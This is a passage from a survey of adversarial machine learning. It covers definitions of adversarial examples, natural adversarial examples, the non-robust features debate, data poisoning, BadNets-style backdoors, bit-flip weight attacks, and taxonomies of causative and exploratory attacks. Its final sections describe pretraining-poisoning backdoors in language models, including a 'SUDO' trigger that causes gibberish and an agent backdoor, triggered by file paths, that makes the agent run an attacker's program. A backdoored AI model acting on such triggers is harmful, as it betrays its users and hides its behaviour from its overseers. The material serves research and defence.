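The last row of the table, −0.05 to 0.1, is an adversarial example only under the error-region definition, because the correct label changes but the model's label stays the same. Researchers call such inputs invariance-based adversarial examples. For instance, someone might add strokes to a handwritten 3 until it is plainly an 8, but the network might still label it a 3.

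Most attacks aim for the opposite, a new prediction for an unchanged object. Defending against them can make invariance-based errors more likely. Suppose the developer of the one-number model requires it to give the same label to everything within 0.15 of a training example at −0.05. The model must then label 0.1 negative, which is wrong. A test that uses the corrupted-instance definition would count this answer as correct, because it compares the answer with the correct label at −0.05. Such a conflict is unlikely with changes of 4/255 to a photograph but becomes more likely as the budget grows.

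Nie, Zhang and colleagues (*A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, 2025) reverse the usual gradient methods to make inputs that differ greatly from the original but get the same answer. They found such inputs throughout the input space, not only near ordinary examples. Whether the model's answer is an error depends on what the altered input shows. If a cat image has been heavily altered, the answer "cat" is correct if the image still recognisably shows a cat and wrong if it now shows a dog. If the image has turned into noise, none of the model's labels is correct, and the error-region definition gives no clear answer unless c includes an option such as "none of these".

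### Does an adversarial input have to be close to a normal one?

A wrong label for an altered picture is much less surprising if the picture no longer looks like the original. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) uses the example of a panda, where getting a new label "may sound trivial" unless the altered picture still resembles the first one. If an altered input x′ is close enough to the original x, a tester can also assume that both have the same correct label, without asking anyone to label x′.

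Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that real attackers seldom need this kind of closeness. They sorted attacks by what the attacker is free to submit and looked for a realistic case of each.

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
|---|---|
| A given input with changes that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any changes that preserve its content | An illegal stream of a boxing match that must get past a copyright detector |
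| Any input that doesn't arouse suspicion | A disguise that must also get past security guards |
| Any input that carries the attacker's content | Spam, or malware that still runs |
| Anything | A face shown to a stolen phone |

People watching an illegal stream of a match don't mind if the picture is cropped. Spammers can write a new message from scratch, so there may be no original for it to resemble. Undetectable changes might help some attackers go unnoticed for longer, but Gilmer and colleagues could find no product or service where attackers had to limit themselves to undetectable changes.

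"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" examines the scenarios that other papers used to justify small perturbations. Someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over or cover it with a bag. A driver who wants to avoid speeding tickets can use a clear spray meant to overexpose the number plate in photographs, which would work even if a person, rather than a computer, read the plate. An intruder at a guarded checkpoint would do better with a good prosthetic disguise than with patterned glasses that fool only the computer.

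Norms are also a poor measure of what people notice. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is hard to see, but it changes most pictures by a large amount in every norm. Two altered pictures can be the same ℓ2 distance from the original even though one looks almost unchanged and the other looks badly damaged.

Gilmer and colleagues tested whether a network that resists changes within a norm limit also resists changes outside it. They used the MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues, which had withstood many attempts to break it with ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3. They changed only background pixels that were not next to the digit, but by any amount, and the network's accuracy fell to zero. A cruder attack drew a line across the digit at a random angle and needed a median of only six queries to find a mistake. Raising the limit would not solve the problem, because a limit high enough to include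 the background changes would also include pictures of other digits.

In the simplest attack in their paper, the "test set attack", the attacker submits unmodified inputs until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs. An attacker would need about 8 tries on average against Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, compared with 21 against the version without adversarial training.

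Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagreed with part of this argument in a separate passage of the paper. He argued that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find, repeat and transfer them. FGSM images are a tiny share of all possible images, but anyone with access to the model's gradient can produce one. On this view, the right balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness depends on how often attackers appear. In one comparison of models, one defence was worth its loss of ordinary accuracy only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

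Norms are still useful as a test because they allow a program to check thousands of altered images without a human judge and different laboratories to compare results. Certificates such as those from randomised smoothing would also be meaningless without them. Gilmer and colleagues say that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy intended small-norm examples as an easily evaluated toy problem whose solution might carry over to harder ones. By 2018 the best solutions trained directly on the test and did not seem to carry over.

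*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which an attacker's picture need not be close to any existing picture. Each defender submits a model that must label pictures "bird" or "bicycle", or abstain. Attackers get the model's code and parameters and may submit any picture. An attack succeeds if every human judge agrees that the picture clearly shows one of the two objects and the model confidently gives it the other label. One such mistake defeats the model. To rule out models that always abstain, the rules require correct answers on at least 80% of a set of ordinary pictures. The first defender whose model went undefeated for 90 days would win half of the prize money.

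The human judges establish the correct label, c(x′), directly, so they replace the norm. Closeness is therefore best seen as easily measured evidence that the correct label hasn't changed, rather than as part of what makes an input adversarial. But judging is slow, and the proposed rules limited each team to ten attacks a day.

### Does someone have to intend the error?

Gilmer and colleagues adopt an earlier definition by Goodfellow and others, in which an adversarial example is any input that an attacker has intentionally designed to cause a model to make a mistake. The definition doesn't require a small change or an original input, so it covers a cropped video of a boxing match, a face disguised with a wig, and the cropped and blurred phishing pages in the previous section. This seems right, since requiring a small perturbation would exclude most of the attacks that criminals are known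 to have used.

Harder cases have the error without an obvious attacker. Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, collected 7,500 unmodified photographs that networks get wrong. To find pictures of dragonflies, for example, they did the following:

1. They downloaded 81,413 photographs that users of the website iNaturalist had labelled as dragonflies.
2. They removed every photograph that either of two ResNet-50 networks labelled correctly, or to which either gave the correct label with more than 15% confidence. This left 8,925.
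3. They limited how often the same confusion could appear, which left 1,452.
4. They picked 80 clear pictures by hand.

The resulting collection, ImageNet-A, covers 200 categories. A new ResNet-50, not used in the selection, labelled 2.17% of the pictures correctly, compared with about 90% or more for ordinary pictures of the same categories. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated human accuracy on ImageNet-A at about 90%. The networks often relied on backgrounds and textures, for example by associating snow with shovels. Adversarial training did not help, and the network they tested with it scored 1.68%. A vision transformer, a newer design, reached 28.2%. These figures describe networks from several years ago, but they show that ordinary photographs could fool networks about as thoroughly as computed perturbations did, and that the errors transferred between networks.

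The people who took these photographs wanted pictures of dragonflies, not images that would fool a network. The only deliberate step was selecting them. Selection should still count as designing an attack, because someone who tries a thousand photographs to find one that gets past a filter has the same aim as someone who computes a perturbation, and gets the same result. But this means you can't tell from the pixels whether an input is adversarial. The same dragonfly picture causes an ordinary error when a naturalist uploads it, but is part of an attack when someone chooses it because the model fails on it.

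Intent is a property of the attack, and it affects the risk more than the repair. For example, the same software change can protect a pair of cameras from both striped fences and patterns projected by an attacker. But a model that is wrong on 1% of inputs will fail by accident about 1% of the time, while an attacker who finds one reliable error can cause it every time.

### Real patterns that people can't see

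Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these errors often occur when nothing has gone wrong in training, though calling them mistakes suggests otherwise. The linear explanation left open why decision boundaries pass so close to ordinary images. The paper attributes this to patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. A network that learns to be as accurate as possible will use these patterns.

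They define a feature as any function φ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, they call a feature

- useful if the average of y·φ(x) is above zero, and
- robustly useful if the average is still above zero after an attacker has chosen the worst permitted δ for each image.

A useful feature that fails the second test is non-robust. Suppose cats are labelled +1 and dogs −1. Overall brightness is 0.9 in 90% of cat pictures and 0.1 in the rest, and the shares are reversed for dogs. One corner pixel is 0.51 in every cat picture and 0.49 in every dog picture. Scaled as above, both features are always +1 or −1. The usefulness of brightness is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and that of the corner pixel is 1. If an attacker may change each pixel by 0.03, scaled brightness can move by only 0.03/0.4 = 0.075, so its usefulness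 falls to 0.725. The scaled corner pixel can move by 0.03/0.01 = 3, so its usefulness falls to −2. Ordinary training would favour the corner pixel, even though nobody looking at the pictures would notice it.

Ilyas and colleagues then tested whether real data contain such features. In their best-known experiment, they did the following:

1. Take a training image, such as a dog, and choose a wrong label for it, such as "frog".
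2. Use a trained network to compute a small perturbation that makes the network label the image a frog.
3. Save the altered image, which still looks like a dog, with the label "frog".
4. Repeat this for the whole training set, and train a new network on the result.
5. Test the new network on ordinary images with their correct labels.

The new training set looks entirely mislabelled to a person. If the perturbations were meaningless, the new network should learn nothing useful from it. The researchers chose the wrong labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in another, so that, for example, every dog was labelled "frog". The fixed rule is the harder test, because a network that relied on what people can see would call real dogs frogs.

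| Training set | Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images | Accuracy on ordinary images from a restricted version of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give 10% on CIFAR-10. The new networks had therefore learned something from the perturbations that also helped them recognise real frogs.

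In another experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built new training images that kept only the features an adversarially trained network used. For each original image, they started from an unrelated one and adjusted it until that network's last internal layer produced nearly the same output for both. A new network trained on these images without any adversarial examples was fairly robust. When they used an ordinary network to build the images instead, the network trained on them was accurate but had almost no robustness. Some of the vulnerability therefore comes from the data, not only from the training method.

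The theory also explains transfer. Networks that learn from similar data pick up similar fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns for one network should affect the others too. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the set with the fixed rule. The designs that learned more from this set were also fooled more often by the original network's adversarial examples.

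### Replies and later tests

The online journal *Distill* published six comments on the paper in August 2019. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019), the overview of the exchange, reports that the commenters repeated many of the experiments, with no failed attempts. Most of the disagreement was about what the results meant.

Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suspected that the perturbations also contained faint traces of robust features. To test this, he trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. After training on the set with random labels, it reached 23.5% accuracy on ordinary images, well above chance, but it reached only 6.81% after training on the set labeled by the fixed rule. Robust features therefore explain some of the result with random labels, while the result with the fixed rule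 remains valid.

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, made adversarial examples that don't rely on useful features. His attack pushes an image towards a wrong label on one network while keeping ten similar networks correct:

minimise L(f, x′, t) + the average of L(fᵢ, x′, y) over the ten other networks

For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, he compared this attack with ordinary PGD.

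| Attack | Fooled the intended network | Caused the same wrong label in a newly trained network | Accuracy on ordinary images after training on the altered ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

Nakkiran's examples fooled their target just as well but hardly transferred to other networks, and a network trained on them learned nothing useful about the correct labels. Some adversarial examples are therefore quirks of a single network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) keeps the distinction and calls such examples "adversarial bugs".

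Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns in the data. Each image was all black or all white, with slight noise, and 10% of the labels were wrong. A network that had memorised the wrong labels changed its answer for almost every test image after a perturbation of 0.01, although a different classifier could have withstood perturbations of 0.9.

In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) accepted these results. They said they had never meant that all adversarial examples come from useful features, only that many do, so removing the bugs would not be enough. They added that the lack of transfer in Nakkiran's results supports their explanation of why other examples do transfer.

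They also said that networks trained with the fixed rule learn the fragile patterns better than the visible ones. Nakkiran's own repetition with PGD gives mixed support. With ℓ2 changes, the new network gave the correct label to 33.2% of ordinary images and the label that the rule pairs with the visible content to 27.3%. With ℓ∞ changes, the figures were 23.7% and 40.4%, so the visible patterns had more influence in that case.

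Later work has extended the theory and limited it. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that networks trained in the ordinary way mainly learn non-robust features from simplified data in which those features are dense and robust ones are sparse. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) repeats the relabelling experiment on medical images and concludes that they also contain useful non-robust features. But *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) found that these features were much less useful to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in missing parts of a picture. Li, Wang and colleagues, who wrote the paper, call non-robust features shortcuts that suit one kind of training. This result weakens the claim that the features are as real as ears and tails, but not the finding that classifiers use them.

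A network that labels a picture of a dog "frog" is still wrong, even if it relied on a pattern, added by an attacker, that really does predict frogs in ordinary pictures. By the error-region definition, the answer is an error whatever caused it. But Ilyas and colleagues' results undermine the idea that the error must come from a fault in training. The researchers call adversarial examples a "human phenomenon", because people decide which changes shouldn't matter, and ordinary training doesn't include that decision.

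### How people see altered images

The correct label c(x′) usually comes from people, so it is only as reliable as their perception. Gilmer and colleagues note that perturbed images can also fool people who have little time to look. Diochnos and colleagues add that the images in that experiment were so confusing that "I do not know" would have been a reasonable answer. When a perturbation fools both a model and a hurried viewer in the same way, the model has made an error if the correct label is what someone would say after a careful look. The model isn't clearly wrong if the correct label is what the hurried viewer would say, because the perturbation has then changed the correct label too.

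People can also partly predict how a network will label an adversarial image. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, describes experiments in which people saw such images and chose the label they thought a computer would give. For most of the images, they picked the computer's label at a rate well above chance, so people can evidently see at least some of the patterns. But the experimenters asked them to guess the computer's label, not to say what the picture showed, and someone can see why a computer might call a pattern an animal without believing that it is one. The results are therefore weak evidence that the computer's labels are reasonable.

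The same paper suggests that people may miss non-robust features because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because they can't take in fine patterns spread across a whole image. In either case, a network could be using real information that no human judge can check. The bird-or-bicycle contest avoids such disputes by accepting only pictures that all the judges agree on, so it doesn't test how models handle the others.

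## Data poisoning, backdoors and altered weights

An attacker who cannot alter a model's input may still be able to change the model. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, give the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's emails. The retailer can't edit those emails, so evasion is impossible. But if the filter learns from the mail that people receive, the retailer can influence it by sending those people emails.

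### The two problems side by side

Evasion searches for a change to an input while the parameters θ stay fixed. Poisoning searches over training data D′, and the parameters are whatever training produces from that data:

- Evasion: choose a small δ to maximise L(θ, x + δ, y).
- Poisoning: choose D′, within limits, to maximise the average of L(θ′, x, y) over ordinary inputs, where θ′ minimises the training loss on D′.

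An attacker who wants a mistake on one particular input replaces the average with the loss on that input. Either way, the attacker can judge a choice of D′ only by training a model on it or predicting the result. Adversarial training is also a nested problem, but the developer's choice of θ is the outer problem and the attack is the inner one.

A classifier with a single parameter, a threshold, shows the difference. It labels numbers below the threshold A and numbers above it B, and training puts the threshold halfway between the averages of the two classes. If the A examples are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 and the B examples are 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, the threshold is (0.3 + 0.8)/2 = 0.55. The table shows three ways to change the label of an input of 0.60.

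| Attack | What the attacker changes | Threshold | Input | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.55 | 0.60 | B |
| Evasion | The input | 0.55 | 0.54 | A |
| Poisoning | The training data, by adding 1.0 with the label A | 0.64 | 0.60 | A |
| Altered weights | The stored threshold | 0.65 | 0.60 | A |

The poisoned example raises the average of the A examples to 0.475 and the threshold to 0.64. Every input between 0.55 and 0.64 now gets the label A, no matter who submits it, whereas evasion affects only the input the attacker changed.

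Here the attacker can calculate exactly how the added example moves the threshold. For a deep network, the same calculation would require applying the chain rule back through the whole training run, which Fowl, Chiang and colleagues (2021) call intractable in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. Most poisoning methods for deep networks therefore avoid or approximate this calculation.

### Poisoning a support vector machine

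The calculation is feasible for SVMs. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) considered an attacker who knows the learning algorithm and the training data and can add an example with any label. They acknowledged that attackers rarely know the training data, but said an attacker could collect similar data instead.

The attacker fixes the label of the new example x_c and looks for the pixel values that do the most damage on a separate set of validation images:

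choose x_c to maximise Σₖ max(0, 1 − yₖ · s(xₖ))

Here yₖ is +1 or −1, and s is the score from an SVM trained with x_c included. A term is zero when the SVM classifies an image correctly with room to spare, and it grows as the score moves towards the wrong side. The attack then works as follows:

1. Copy a training image from one class and give it the label of the other.
2. Train the SVM with this image included.
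3. Compute the gradient of the validation loss with respect to the image's pixels, including their effect on the trained SVM.
4. Move the image a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and update the SVM.
5. Repeat operations 3 and 4 until the loss almost stops rising.

The third operation is possible because moving one training example slightly usually changes an SVM's solution smoothly, so the attacker can predict the new boundary.

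Biggio, Nelson and Laskov tested the attack on pairs of MNIST digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. In their example runs, adding one attack image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The same image with only its label changed raised it much less. The attack straightened the lower part of a 7 labelled as a 1, making it look more like a 1.

One image in a hundred is a small share, but each image in such a small training set has an unusually large influence. The results also varied widely between runs. The attack requires control of the label, a limitation that Biggio, Nelson and Laskov acknowledged. A spammer, for example, can send any message but can't make the recipient mark it as legitimate.

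*Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, a 2014 follow-up, covers both evasion and poisoning. In its poisoning attack, the attacker does not manipulate the test data. The paper notes that poisoning can work on classifiers that keep learning from data they receive in use, so an attacker doesn't always need access before a system launches.

### Backdoors

A poisoned model that makes many mistakes is easy to notice. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, made networks that worked normally unless the input contained a chosen trigger. They considered a user who pays someone else to train a network, or who downloads a trained network and adapts it. The user specifies the network's design and checks its accuracy on images the trainer has not seen. The trainer can add training examples with any labels, change the training settings or set the parameters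 by hand.

For MNIST, the trigger was one bright pixel or a small pattern of bright pixels in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues copied some of the training images, added the trigger, gave the copies wrong labels of their choice and trained the network on both the original images and the copies. The attack worked even when the copies made up 10% of the training set. They tried all 90 ways of turning one digit into another with the single pixel. Across these attacks, the network failed to give the chosen wrong label on at most 0.09% of images with the trigger, and its error rate on ordinary images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points.

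They then trained a detector on photographs of American road signs. The triggers were a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower, each about the size of a Post-it note.

| Network | Average accuracy on ordinary signs | Stop signs with the trigger labelled as speed limits |
|---|---|---|
| Honestly trained | 90.0% | Not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 90.3% |
| Bomb | 87.1% | 94.2% |
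| Flower | 90.2% | 93.7% |

In the network with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed limit signs was 76.3%, down from 88.3%. This drop does not show in the averages, but a user who checked each type of sign might have become suspicious. Gu and colleagues also put a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence, though this was only one photograph.

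The backdoor partly survived when a user adapted the network to Swedish signs by retraining its last layers on clean data. The adapted network correctly labelled 74.9% of ordinary Swedish signs but only 61.6% of those with the trigger, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network trained without the backdoor. When Gu and colleagues multiplied the weights leading into groups of units that responded only to the trigger by 20 before the user adapted the network, accuracy fell to 45.1% on signs with the trigger and 68.3% on ordinary signs.

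A backdoor trigger resembles an adversarial patch, since both are visible objects that cause a wrong label. But a patch attacker has to compute a pattern that works on a model trained without tampering, while a backdoor attacker can choose almost any object and train the model to respond to it. Both attackers must still get the object into the input.

### Poisons with correct labels

Gu and colleagues' training set contained stop signs labelled as speed limits, which anyone who inspected it would find. Shafahi and colleagues wanted poisoned images that a careful person would label as the attacker hopes. An attacker could then leave the images on the web until someone collected and labelled them. Shafahi and colleagues also wanted to control how the network classified one chosen image, the target, without altering it. Their attack assumes that the attacker knows the network and its parameters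 but not the rest of the training data.

The attacker picks an ordinary base image b from the class whose label the target t should get, then computes the poison p:

p = the x that minimises ‖h(x) − h(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here h(x) is the output of the network's last internal layer, just before the logits. The first term brings the poison's h(x) close to the target's, and the second keeps the poison looking like the base image to people. With a frog as the base and an airplane as the target, the poison looks like a frog, but the original network would classify it as an airplane. The poison is therefore an adversarial example for the original network. When someone labels it "frog" and retrains the network on it, the decision boundary moves to put the poison on the frog side, and the nearby airplane can end up on that side too.

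This worked best in transfer learning, where the user keeps a trained network and retrains only its final layer. Shafahi and colleagues used Inception v3 to tell dogs from fish, with 900 training images of each and one poisoned image, which made up less than 0.06% of the data. They ran the experiment 1,099 times with different targets, and the network mislabelled every target. Its accuracy on other images fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The set-up partly explains the perfect success rate, because the final layer had more weights (2,048) than there were training images and could fit any label for the poisoned image.

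When the user retrained every layer of a small CIFAR-10 network, a single poisoned image failed because training changed the earlier layers until the network no longer represented that image and the target similarly. To prevent this, Shafahi and colleagues used 50 poisoned images per attack, each made from a different base image with a faint copy of the target blended in at up to 30% opacity. About 60% of these attacks made the network classify a bird as a dog. When the goal was to have an airplane classified as a frog, 53% of attacks succeeded with randomly chosen airplanes and 70% with the airplanes that the network had classified with the least confidence.

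Poisoning was easier in these tests than it would be against an unknown network trained from scratch, because the attacker knew the parameters and the user started with a trained network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (Zhu, 2019) made correctly labelled poisons for networks unknown to the attacker. *MetaPoison* (2020) demonstrated the first such attack on deep networks trained from scratch, using an approximation of the full poisoning problem.

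### Evasion perturbations as poison

Fowl and colleagues found a simpler way to avoid the calculation through training. They trained a network on clean data, held its parameters θ* fixed and ran an evasion attack on every training image:

choose small δ₁, δ₂, … to maximise the sum of L(θ*, xᵢ + δᵢ, yᵢ)

The attackers altered the images with 250 steps of PGD and kept the correct labels. Someone else then trained a new network from scratch on these images, and the attackers did not need to know its design or training settings. In a second version, the attack pushed all images of one class towards the same wrong class, such as every hen towards "ostrich". The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary test images.

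| Training images | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 94.56% | 66.56% |
| Any wrong label, changes up to 4/255 | 40.14% | 45.07% |
| Any wrong label, up to 8/255 | 6.25% | 36.63% |
| Chosen wrong class, up to 4/255 | 23.79% | 3.57% |
| Chosen wrong class, up to 8/255 | 7.25% | 1.45% |

Random noise of up to 8/255 only reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to 90.52%, while several of the poisoned networks did worse than guessing. The direction of the changes therefore matters as much in poisoning as in evasion.

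The corner pixel from the discussion of non-robust features shows how this can happen. The pixel is 0.51 in every cat picture and 0.49 in every dog picture, and an attacker may change it by 0.03. To make the first network confuse the two animals, the attacker raises the pixel to 0.52 in dog pictures and lowers it to 0.48 in cat pictures, but keeps the correct labels. A new network that is trained on these pictures and relies on this pixel learns that a high value means "dog". It then misclassifies every unaltered picture, because cats have the higher value there.

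Two checks by Fowl and colleagues support this explanation. When an attack had pushed images of dogs towards the label "cat", the new network classified ordinary images of cats as dogs. When they gave each altered image the wrong label that the first network had assigned to it, accuracy on ordinary images rose from 6.25% to 75.69%. This agrees with the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues.

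These large effects require changes to nearly all the training data. When 10% of the CIFAR-10 images were clean, the new network reached 85.34% accuracy, slightly better than the 82.30% it reached with the clean images alone. Fowl and colleagues had in mind a social media company that protects its users by altering their photographs before publishing them, so that nobody can train a good model on copies. In a face-recognition test, they altered only the protected people's photographs, and accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%.

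Adversarial training restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 83.01%. It computes new perturbations throughout training, so the network can't rely on one fixed set of patterns.

### Changing stored weights

An attacker can also change the parameters of a finished model without altering the training data or the inputs. A computer stores each weight as a row of bits. Suppose it stores the weights of the four-pixel classifier, (−1, 2, 0, −2), as four-bit whole numbers in which the first bit counts as −8. The weight 2 is 0010, and changing its first bit gives 1010, or −8 + 2 = −6. The image (0.5, 0.8, 0.3, 0.4) originally scored 0.5 and got the label A. With the new weight, the same image scores −0.5 − 4.8 + 0 − 0.8 + 0.2 = −5.9 and gets the label B.

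A large network's weights are stored in many millions of bits, and flipping any one of them usually makes little difference. Rakin, He and Fan (2019), in *Bit-Flip Attack*, found the bits that matter by using the gradient of the loss with respect to the stored bits, which is almost the same gradient that training uses to lower the loss. In each layer, they temporarily flipped the bit with the largest gradient and measured the loss. They kept the flip that raised the loss most across all layers, then repeated the search.

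Flipping 13 of the 93 million bits in a ResNet-18 network reduced its ImageNet accuracy from 69.8% to 0.1%, the same as guessing. Flipping 100 random bits lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point. Finding the 13 bits required access to the weights and a sample of 256 images, but not the training data or the correct labels.

Rakin and colleagues assumed that the attacker could flip any chosen bit. But Rowhammer, which flips bits in a memory chip by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows, works only on some memory cells. *ROBBIN* (2026) cites a figure of 0.05% for the share that are vulnerable, and their positions differ from device to device. Hammering can also flip other bits nearby, and one unwanted change can ruin the model.

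Attackers can work around these limits. In *BridgeHammer*, Wang, Roy and Fei (2026) planted backdoors in models on an Intel computer whose main processor and graphics processor share memory. The attacker knows the model and runs another program on the same computer. This program finds the vulnerable bits in memory and designs the backdoor around them. It then gets the relevant weights placed there and flips the bits after the model has loaded. Across three networks in two number formats, the models gave the attacker's label to an average of 88.9% of inputs with the trigger, and their accuracy on ordinary inputs averaged 86.3%. The attack did not alter the models' training, but someone still had to put the trigger in the input.

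### Backdoors in language models

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a large language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in text from the public web, to which anyone can contribute. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker controls a fixed share of this text, such as 0.1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to poison their largest model, which was trained on 260 billion tokens. A 0.1% share would be 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of the length used in the study.

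Each poisoned document contained up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and 400 to 900 random tokens. The attacker could add these documents to the pretraining data but had no other control over training. Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, using about 20 tokens per parameter. They ran each set-up three times, for 72 models in total.

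With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger and normal text without it, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. They counted an increase of 50 in perplexity as a successful attack, and the models finished training with increases of more than 200.

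In fine-tuning, a later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, the number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present. For a given number of poisoned examples, increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the success rate.

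Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text could weaken a backdoor, but they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive realistic fine-tuning and safety training. They also did not know whether more complex behaviour would need more documents. Anthropic, an AI company whose researchers took part, adds in its summary that the trend may not continue in larger models.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a backdoor meant to cause a more harmful behaviour, in which an agent downloads and runs an attacker's program. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", which could occur in an ordinary request. The other was a rare string of symbols that the attacker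 would have to place where the agent would read it.

When 0.1% of the pretraining text was poisoned, the file-path backdoor worked on 92.7% of test prompts in the largest model, 51.9% in the middle one and 13.1% in the smallest. A prompt counted as a success if any of 32 attempts produced the harmful command, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The rare-string trigger worked on 10.5% of prompts in the largest model. Documents that stated the rule in ordinary prose, as if describing a routine procedure, worked much better than imitation conversations, which reached 3.2% with the file-path trigger.

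Later training on clean data therefore doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. But 0.1% was about 500,000 documents in this experiment. With 2,500 documents, the rare string worked on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run, even with 32 attempts per prompt. Hu and colleagues did not test the file-path trigger with so few documents. Their results give no reason to think that 250 documents would plant a dependable backdoor of this kind.

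According to Anthropic, attackers find it harder to get text into the training data than to write enough of it. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied one possible route, public discussion pages on other people's websites, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They developed a way to estimate whether planted text would survive web crawling and the filtering developers do before training, and concluded that poisoning through such pages is feasible.

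## Does "adversarial attack" include training-time manipulation?

Researchers use "adversarial attack" in two senses. The narrow sense covers only evasion, which excludes poisoning data, planting backdoors and altering weights. The broad sense covers any deliberate attack on a learning system, including its training. Few people argue openly for either sense, and most of the disagreement appears in definitions, footnotes and titles. Some papers use both senses.

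### Causative and exploratory attacks

Early theory about learning with an adversary concerned manipulation of training data. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) traces it to Michael Kearns and Ming Li, who studied an adversary that corrupts training examples. They proved that a learner can generally keep its error rate below r only if the adversary controls less than r/(1 + r) of the training data, or about 9% for an error rate of 10%.

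Barreno and colleagues used the example of a system that learns to tell ordinary network traffic from intrusions. They divided attacks on such systems by the attacker's influence:

- Causative attacks alter the training process by influencing the training data.
- Exploratory attacks leave training alone and use other methods, such as probing the finished system, to discover information.

They also classified attacks by whether they target particular inputs or any input that works, and by whether they let harmful inputs through or cause so many errors that the system becomes unusable. Under this scheme, evasion is usually an exploratory attack that lets a harmful input through. "Exploratory" is broader than "evasion" because it also covers learning about a model without fooling it.

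Barreno and colleagues used "attack" for manipulation at both training and test time, and the one attack they analysed mathematically was causative, meaning that it influenced training. Their detector accepts any data point within a fixed distance of the average of its training data, then retrains on the points it has accepted. An attacker who supplies all the new points can gradually move the average towards something the detector should reject. If the detector starts with N training points, moving the average by D times the fixed distance takes at least N(e^D − 1) attack points. With 1,000 training points, the minimum is about 1,700 attack points for D = 1 and 6,400 for D = 2.

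Three of the same researchers helped write *Adversarial Machine Learning*, in which Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) describe the field as the study of machine learning "against an adversarial opponent". They present an attack as a game:

1. The defender chooses a learning algorithm.
2. The attacker chooses how to corrupt the training data, the later inputs or both.
3. The algorithm learns a model from the training data.
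4. The model labels the later inputs.

An exploratory attacker can corrupt only the inputs a model receives after training, while a causative attacker can corrupt the training data and sometimes those later inputs too. Backdoors therefore fit this scheme without needing their own category.

Huang and colleagues also use "evasion" for a goal that poisoning can achieve. In one experiment, an attacker wanted to flood a network without triggering a detector of unusual traffic. The attacker added junk traffic while the detector was learning, which made it less sensitive to large volumes on the route the attacker planned to flood. When the junk raised traffic by an average of 10%, the share of floods the detector missed rose from 3.67% to 28%. Huang and colleagues call this share the attacker's "evasion success", though the attacker had changed the training data and did nothing to disguise the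 flood.

### How the phrase narrowed

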